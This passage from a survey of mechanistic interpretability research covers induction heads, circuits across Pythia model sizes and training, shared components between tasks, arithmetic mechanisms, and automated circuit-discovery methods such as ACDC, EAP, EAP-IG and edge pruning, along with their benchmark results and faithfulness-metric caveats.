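Two events can coincide because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. To let induction work without help from an earlier layer, they gave each head a trainable number $\alpha$ that mixes the previous position's key into the current one:

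$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before.

The most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from ablating them. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seems to come from these heads. Ablating them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but some of that effect could come from interactions between the heads and the MLP layers, so it is harder to say that the heads account for most in-context learning in these models.

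Olsson and colleagues had no complete ablations for the largest models, and they tested the altered keys only in models of one and two layers. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one, so two changes in a large model are more likely to fall between the same pair of snapshots. They also give a plausible alternative explanation, that the model may be learning in that window how to make heads in different layers work together in general. A large model has many more heads, so it could form other useful combinations at the same time, and those might matter more than induction.

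A few heads in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. One that meets the random-token definition also attends from a sentence in French or German to the matching place in an earlier translation. Another was tested on lines such as "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a colour or a month and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention goes to earlier lines of the same category. Olsson and colleagues picked these examples by hand and say they show only that a broader role for induction heads is plausible.

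More recently, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three models of intermediate size while the models predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm. This is good causal evidence that induction heads matter at those sizes, at least on a task where a model has to learn the pattern from the sequence itself. The 3-billion-parameter result is also consistent with the worry that larger models have additional ways to do the same thing, though one model is weak evidence for a trend.

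### The Pythia models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether whole circuits recur across model sizes and during training. The team used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers trained every size on the same data and saved 154 checkpoints of each. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. In larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they tested only behaviour.

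They chose four tasks that even small models can do:

- indirect object identification
- greater-than
- choosing a pronoun to match a name, such as "he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't"
- subject–verb agreement, such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"

At each checkpoint they scored the model's connections with an automated method and searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

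Models of different sizes learned a given task after a similar amount of training, and all but the weakest finished at about the same level. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On indirect object identification, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with between 410 million and 2.8 billion. The relevant heads also appeared at similar times. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with Olsson and colleagues' results. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the model became able to do the task or just before.

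To see whether the algorithm stays the same, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the indirect object circuit of the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training. It has the same main stages as the one in GPT-2 Small. They then measured, for each stage of the circuit, how much of the work the known types of head do:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total effect of the heads of known types}}{\text{total effect of all heads that feed this stage}}$$

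Each score is a ratio of effects, measured as absolute changes in the logit difference under path patching. At the last stage, the score is the direct effect of the name movers and copy suppression heads on the logits, divided by the direct effect of all heads. This score was above 70%, and the scores for the other stages were generally above 50%. None changed dramatically after the circuit formed, and they were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

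The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main successor head, a type that raises the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as head 11.0 took it on. Performance on the tasks held steady. A list of heads like the one for GPT-2 Small can therefore become inaccurate as a model trains further, even if the description of each group's role remains correct.

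The algorithm itself also differed between models. Duplicate-token heads appear in the circuits of larger Pythia models but not in that of the 160-million-parameter model. Copy suppression heads hurt performance on this task in GPT-2 Small but help in Pythia, because in Pythia they mainly suppress the name that occurs twice.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of parts in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect object identification and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues think that in larger models more heads share each role, rather than each head having a more specialised role. If so, someone who already knows the algorithm from a small model still has more parts to find and check in a large one.

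These results are the best evidence that a circuit found in a small model can be informative about a larger one, but they cover a narrow range. A stage with a score of 50% gets half of its input from heads that fit none of the known types, and the score doesn't show what those heads do. Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm in this way for only one of the four tasks. They also note that the Pythia models share an architecture and a training setup, so their circuits may be more alike than those of models from different developers. They expect that harder tasks, which small models can't do, might allow more varied algorithms.

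### Parts shared between two tasks

Parts of a circuit might also recur across tasks within one model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared indirect object identification with the Colored Objects task. Each Colored Objects prompt starts with one solved example, to show that the answer should be a colour. It might then list a green cup, a red pen and a black hat, followed by a question about the pen's colour.

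"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small does poorly on Colored Objects, which meant first finding the indirect object circuit in the larger model. All the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described were present. The main difference was the negative name mover, head 19.1. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, it attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model answer correctly. It has the largest effect on the logit difference of any head.

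Path patching on Colored Objects revealed a similar procedure:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the object in the question ("pen") has appeared before.
2. Three "content gatherer" heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) bring information about the question to the last position. Merullo and colleagues took the name from a study of multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model.
3. Mover heads attend to the colour words and copy the one they attend to most.

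Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were common to both tasks. The content gatherers, which direct the movers towards the right word, replace the S-inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from the wrong one. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the level expected from guessing among the three colours. Blocking this attention in randomly chosen heads in the same layers made no difference.

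GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours on the list, but it often chose the wrong one. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Altering only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

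The rise in accuracy shows that the mover heads respond to an inhibition signal in the same way on two quite different kinds of prompt. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, which depends on the decision to count the top 2% of heads. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap. The experiment doesn't show that the model could solve the task unaided, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to direct the heads to them.

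They also chose the second task because they expected it to need a similar process. For contrast, they cite the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small, which they say has essentially no overlap with the indirect object circuit. That is a slight exaggeration, since the two circuits share two induction heads.

Similar questions arise when only the prompt changes. Nainani and colleagues (2024) tried the indirect object circuit on altered prompts and found that the model reused it but added input connections, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, heads selected on symbolic prompts also had an effect when the prompts were in ordinary language. But both kinds of prompt called for a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might only have been handling the answer. The same caution applies to the mover heads in Merullo and colleagues'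 study, because both of its tasks end by copying one of several words from the prompt.

### Addition in a toy model and in real language models

The best-known toy result on arithmetic has carried over only in part. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) studied a small transformer trained only on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. The paper found that the network adds by combining angles.

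Let $p$ be the number at which the count starts again, and let $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. The method has three steps:

1. Represent each input as a point on a circle, so that $a$ becomes $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $b$ becomes $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. Combine the two points into the point for the sum, using the identities
$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$
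3. Give each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$. The cosine is 1, its maximum, when $c$ is the right answer.

The network does this for several values of $k$ at once and adds up the results. On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, which is a narrow margin. With $k = 5$, the right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours.

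This is one of the most complete explanations anyone has given of a trained network. But the network learned only that one task, while a language model has to do ordinary addition, where 9 plus 5 is 14, along with many other tasks.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It covered the four basic operations and used only prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers from about layer 16 onwards produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, did most of the computation.

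Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One in layer 24 fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. It can't pick out 158 by itself, but if other neurons do the same for, say, even results or results that end in 8, then 158 can receive more of these small increases than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as a match if there was enough overlap between the prompts that activated it most strongly and the prompts that fit the rule.

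They tested the account in two ways. First, they ablated all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on prompts where the rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other prompts. Second, they used the rules to predict which neurons a particular prompt would depend on. Ablating those neurons did much more damage than ablating the same number whose rules did not apply. The second test is more convincing because they could not have predicted the right neurons for each prompt from poor labels.

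The account explains errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail when too few rules apply, but the prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the prompts it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker, however, on those it got wrong. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so the model's own categories could be different.

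Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a conclusion much closer to the toy result. They found that language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles like those in the modular network with a straight line along which numbers increase. A circle that repeats every 10 puts numbers with the same last digit, such as 4 and 14, at the same point, and the line separates them.

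They propose that the model uses a "Clock" algorithm, which builds the helix for $a+b$ from those for $a$ and $b$ and then reads the answer from it. They give the layers for one model, in which MLP layers 14 to 18 create the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn it into logits. At some layers, this helix, with only 9 parameters, fitted the activations at the last token better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. It also had a strong causal effect on the output. They found the same representation in three models and took this as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock algorithm.

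The two papers disagree about whether there is a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use an unordered collection of rules. They regard the periodic features that other researchers had reported as only part of the explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an ordered computation with a definite intermediate result.

Some of the disagreement may come from describing the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that fires when the sum ends in 8 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' simple rules, but it could also be reading a circle of period 10. The ablations in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* would probably have given much the same results if the neurons belonged to the last stage of the Clock algorithm. Conversely, finding a helix for the sum shows that the model has computed the sum and represents it in that form, but not that it used the trigonometric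 identities to do so. A large collection of rules about sums could also produce activations that a helix fits well.

The studies also differ in scope. The Clock account is about addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each are important for that operation only. An account of addition could therefore be right and still leave much of the model's arithmetic unexplained. The circular representation of numbers is the part of the toy result with the most support in language models. Researchers still dispute whether language models also combine the numbers the way the toy network does.

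### Circuits after further training

Developers usually keep training a model after the initial stage, so a circuit found at one point might not survive in the version that people use. Within the initial stage, changes seem to be gradual. Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic neurons in Pythia-6.9B accumulated steadily from training step 23,000 to 143,000, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how 7-billion-parameter models keep track of entities in a text, and concluded that fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms the model already has.

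A more drastic kind of further training converts an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model. Autoregressive models, like those discussed so far, write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, so it can use text on both sides of a gap. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter autoregressive models with their converted versions: Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA.

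Two of their tasks, indirect object identification and greater-than, need only the text to the left. The other two involve constraints on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and in semantic infilling it must supply a missing phrase that fits the text before and after it. For each model and task, Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 most important connections, or edges, and measured how many of them the original and converted models shared. They also computed the average depth of the important parts,

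$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l l A_l}{\sum_l A_l},$$

where $A_l$ is the total importance of the parts in layer $l$. They reported overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either set. The table converts this to the approximate number shared out of 1,000.

| Task | Models | Shared edges | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5, Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
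| Indirect object | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5, Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen2.5, Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Semantic infilling | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

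Kong and colleagues conclude that on the left-to-right tasks, indirect object identification and greater-than, conversion largely preserves the important pathways or only modestly changes where the computation happens. They conclude that it reorganises the model much more on Countdown and semantic infilling. The layer positions of the important parts support this fairly well. On Countdown and semantic infilling, these parts moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs of models. On indirect object identification they moved slightly later. Greater-than fits less well, because they moved 4 to 6 layers earlier on that task.

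The edge counts are much less favourable to the idea that circuits survive. Even on indirect object identification, the converted models kept only about a third of the top edges in one pair and a sixth in the other. Dream also shares more edges with Qwen2.5 on semantic infilling than on indirect object identification, the opposite of what the conclusion would suggest. A low count does not prove that the algorithm has changed, since the Pythia models kept the same algorithm while heads exchanged roles. But anyone with an edge-by-edge map of the LLaMA-2 circuit would have to redo most of it for DiffuLLaMA.

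Kong and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that both answered correctly, which for Countdown was about 20% of prompts. The conversion also changed the training data, the objective and the way the model produces output together, so their results can't show which of these changes moved the computation.

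## Automated search for circuits

Tigges and colleagues could compare circuits across so many checkpoints and model sizes only because they used a program to score the connections. Such programs treat the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers. Each node adds its output to the residual stream, so an edge runs from it to every later node that reads the stream. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. An automated search scores all of them, while a researcher patching by hand tests a small fraction and chooses each test based on the last result.

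### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of finding a circuit into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, along with prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it. They decide how finely to divide the model. Then they patch repeatedly to strip away everything the behaviour doesn't need. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the last step:

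1. Run the model on corrupted prompts and save every part's output. Begin with a circuit $H$ that contains all the edges, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Start at the model's output and take its incoming edges one by one.
3. Cut an edge by giving the receiving part the sender's corrupted output. Edges cut earlier stay cut.
4. If this moves the circuit's predictions away from the full model's by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
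5. Go to the next part back and repeat, until no edges are left to test.

If $D(H)$ is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, ACDC drops an edge $e$ when

$$D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \tau.$$

On the greater-than prompts, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they include all five of its component types. However, Conmy and colleagues counted 262 edges in the hand-found circuit, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. Some of the others may be unnecessary, because the hand-drawn diagram connects whole groups of components and doesn't show which individual connections matter.

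The 68-edge result also seems to come from a favourable setting. For that run, Conmy and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. They also scored how well ACDC's edges matched the hand-found circuit across a range of thresholds, where 1 is perfect and random choice gets about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.853 with the KL divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference. Someone studying a new behaviour has no hand-found circuit to help them choose these settings.

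On indirect object identification, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the negative name movers. If the search is set to keep the logit difference high, removing a head that lowers it counts as an improvement. With KL divergence, Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative heads, but only by lowering the threshold so far that the circuit had 443 edges and included several heads outside the known circuit.

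ACDC can also miss backups. If either of two edges is enough to sustain the behaviour, ACDC drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

Conmy and colleagues could cut single edges, so they ran a test that Heimersheim and Janiak had lacked the software for. Heimersheim and Janiak's explanation of the docstring circuit implies 37 edges. Keeping only those edges lowered the logit difference from 0.48 in the full model to −1.6, while an ACDC circuit with 258 edges reached 0.58. The connections identified by hand therefore leave out much of what the task requires, even though most of the heads are right.

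### The cost of testing every edge

ACDC must run the model again for every edge. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of parts in the model, and each run takes more computation in a larger model. A small search on indirect object identification took 8 minutes on one A100, an AI processor, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

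CodeLlama-13B has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges, about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small. Each run should also take about 110 times as long, if run time is proportional to the number of parameters. By this rough estimate, a search that takes five hours on GPT-2 Small would take more than seven years on the same hardware, which is why later methods try to avoid testing edges individually.

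### Estimating every edge from a gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these experiments with a calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, start from the gradient of the chosen measure $m$, which gives the rate at which $m$ changes when the numbers passing along an edge change slightly. If that rate stayed the same all the way from the clean value $e_{\text{clean}}$ to the corrupted value $e_{\text{corr}}$, patching the edge would change $m$ by

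$$\Delta m \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial e},$$

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. One run on each prompt provides the two values, and a single backward pass (the calculation that also computes gradients in training) provides the gradients for all the edges at once. The method averages these estimates over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

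As an invented example, suppose that an edge carries two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and that the gradient of the logit difference is (0.5, −0.3). The estimate is

$$(0 - 2)(0.5) + (2 - 1)(-0.3) = -1.3,$$

so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.3. If another edge has the same gradient but changes only from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.9), its estimate is 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.13, and it ranks far below the first.

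Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with ACDC on three tasks. EAP matched the hand-found circuits better on two of them, even though its estimates of patching effects were poor. On the docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

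### When the gradient vanishes

A gradient describes only what happens near the clean value. Suppose, in another invented example, that the logit difference rises by 3 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value would lower the logit difference by 3, but the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

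This happens to every edge when the measure is KL divergence. The divergence between the model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient on the clean run is zero everywhere.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrects for this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean cases. In the example, five evenly spaced points would be 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 3 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 1.2. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives −2.4, much closer to the true −3. More points would bring it closer.

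The actual method, EAP-IG, blends the prompts rather than the activation. If $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge is

$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial e} \right|_{x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')}.$$

Hanna and colleagues found that $n = 5$ was enough, so the method takes about five times as long as plain EAP.

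On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer too low, and little else in the circuit works without that edge. On indirect object identification, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching soon exceeded 0.8.

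These failures occurred even though EAP's circuits contained many of the same heads as the hand-found ones, so matching a known circuit is a weak test of a search method. Overlap between circuits is also a weak test of whether two tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the one for naming a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". Of all the parts in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. This is another reason to be cautious about the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues reported.

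### Edge pruning

Attribution scores each edge as if the rest of the model were intact, which it isn't once thousands of other edges are gone. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead choose all the edges together. They leave the model's weights alone and give each edge a trainable number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean output $y_j$ of part $j$ with its corrupted output $\tilde{y}_j$:

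$$\text{input to part } i = \sum_j \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right].$$

Training adjusts these numbers to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards 0. After training, only edges whose numbers are above a cutoff stay in the circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran the three methods on one H100 processor and compared them on indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 Small's edges. A lower KL divergence is better.

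| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size the ACDC and EAP circuits were worse than guessing. Edge pruning has an advantage because it trains on the same divergence that the table reports, but the test used prompts that none of the searches had seen. The methods' results were much closer on two easier tasks, one with a single template and one with only "he" and "she" as likely answers.

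The largest model they searched was CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and (False or True)", either after an instruction or after three solved examples. The search kept 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges for the instruction prompts and 1,464 for the prompts with examples. The circuit for instruction prompts was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for prompts with examples was right 87.25% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

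Those accuracies overstate how closely the circuits match the model. The first circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of prompts and the second on 91%, which means that many of their differences from the model cancelled out in the averages. The two circuits shared 653 edges, and a circuit made of only those edges answered 72.5% of instruction prompts correctly. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both kinds of prompt.

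The edge pruning search needed 32 H100 processors. An ordinary transformer keeps only the running total in the residual stream, but edge pruning has to store each part's output separately because every later part may read a different combination of those outputs. Memory therefore seriously limits the use of edge pruning on much larger models, even though it needs far fewer runs than ACDC.

### How the methods rank on a common benchmark

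These comparisons use different tasks, circuit sizes and measures. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare the methods under the same conditions. It covers indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The benchmark tests a model on a task only if the model does that task well.

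Each method has to produce circuits of several sizes. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds the parts of a model that help it perform the task, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is best at 0, because it measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's.

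Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep, as edge pruning does, performed best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report scores from a later contest on the benchmark's private test set. A selection shows how much integrated gradients help:

| Task | Model | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG |
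|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Colour questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Harder science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

EAP-IG finds helpful parts better than plain EAP in every row. Its circuits also match Qwen-2.5 much more closely, but they match Llama-3.1 slightly less closely on both kinds of multiple-choice question. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75, so all of these scores are far better than chance.

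Actually patching each edge is not always better than estimating its effect. On indirect object identification, patching had a higher CPR (2.30) than EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small but a lower one (1.21) in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues give no patching scores for the two larger models.

The entry with the contest's best CPR scores averaged three attribution methods with a version of edge pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores, but it covered only the two smallest models. Another entry estimated each edge's effect on repeated samples of the prompts and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. Its circuits matched the models closely in most cases, with a CMD between 0.01 and 0.08, but the CMD was 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on the colour questions.

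The benchmark's CMD score depends little on circuits small enough for a person to study. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up only a hundredth of the range of sizes it covers, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing below that size would add only about 0.01 to its CMD. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is already about 320 edges. The circuits in CodeLlama-13B kept less than 0.04% of the edges, and a method could do very badly at that size and still rank near the top.

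### Two attempts to make search faster

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, October 2025) combined EAP with edge pruning. EAP first uses a lenient cutoff to discard the edges that look least important, and edge pruning then searches the rest. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, this took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for edge pruning alone. The circuits were about equally faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for the hybrid and 0.190 for edge pruning.

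The lenient cutoff matters because EAP gives low scores to some S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. EAP alone lost some of these heads when it kept few edges, while the hybrid kept all four. But halving the time on one task in GPT-2 Small doesn't show that the method works in larger models. The circuits also still had about 6% of the edges, or nearly 2,000.

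Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, avoid patching altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations on many prompts and predicts each part's activation from those of earlier parts. If $X$ holds the recorded activations and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that part $i$ gets in predicting part $j$, the method minimises

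$$\lVert X - A^\top X \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |A_{ij}|,$$

where only earlier parts may predict later ones. The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the remaining weights are the edges. The method needs one run of the model per prompt and no backward pass.

CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds on 17 small models whose circuits were known in advance, while EAP-IG took 49.1. CircuitLasso made slightly more errors, with 3.16 missing or extra edges per circuit compared with 2.98, and most of its errors were missing edges.

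This faster approach gives up causal evidence, because two parts can be active together without either affecting the other. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words such as "himself", which Yin and colleagues regard as a spurious correlation. In ablation tests, the features it selected for judging grammar were about as faithful as those chosen by an older method that uses interventions. But Yin and colleagues acknowledge that methods like edge pruning offer guarantees theirs doesn't, because they optimise faithfulness directly, and they leave a direct comparison to future work.

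Their largest model was Gemma-2-9B, where the method took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the older one. That experiment ranked the features in a single layer by how well they predicted a person's profession from a biography, but it did not trace a circuit through the model. CodeLlama-13B is still the largest model in which any of these methods has found a circuit.

### Explaining what the search returns

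All these methods return a list of parts or connections, usually with scores. Researchers still have to work out what each part reads and computes. They also have to choose the behaviour and the prompts beforehand, so a search can't find behaviours that nobody thought to test.

The list can help researchers form an explanation. Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small picks a pronoun to match a name, and found that the model relies on information stored at unexpected words in the sentence. They then checked that this information also passes through those words when the model runs normally.

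A list of edges can omit details needed to explain a circuit. In the docstring model, for example, ACDC treated head 1.4 as a single node across all positions, so its output could not distinguish the head's different roles at different positions. Splitting every head by position would fix this but also multiply the number of edges to search.

Explaining the circuits in CodeLlama-13B is harder still. The search reduced nearly 4 million edges to about a thousand, but nobody has yet described the algorithm they carry out. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of one circuit and formed a conjecture about it. They describe fully interpreting circuits with hundreds of edges as a remaining challenge, and suggest automating that work too.

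## Tests of published circuits and limits shown by theory

The evidence for a circuit is usually a faithfulness score computed on prompts much like those used to find it, whether a person or a program did the search. Several groups have since looked for flaws in the best-known circuits by changing how the score is computed, searching for prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree, or setting stricter standards.

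### How the choice of ablation changes the score

To test a circuit, a researcher has to decide what to do with the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six such decisions. They include whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what value to put in their place, and whether to ablate at every token or only some. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices.

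Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues got their 87% by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, but the circuit specifies connections as well as heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside it, and respected the token positions it specifies, the median score was well over 100%. They consider this the test that best represents the original hypothesis. Scores were consistently lower when they ablated at every token position, or when they replaced heads' outputs with those from another prompt instead of with averages. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

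A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences across prompts before or after converting them to percentages of the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

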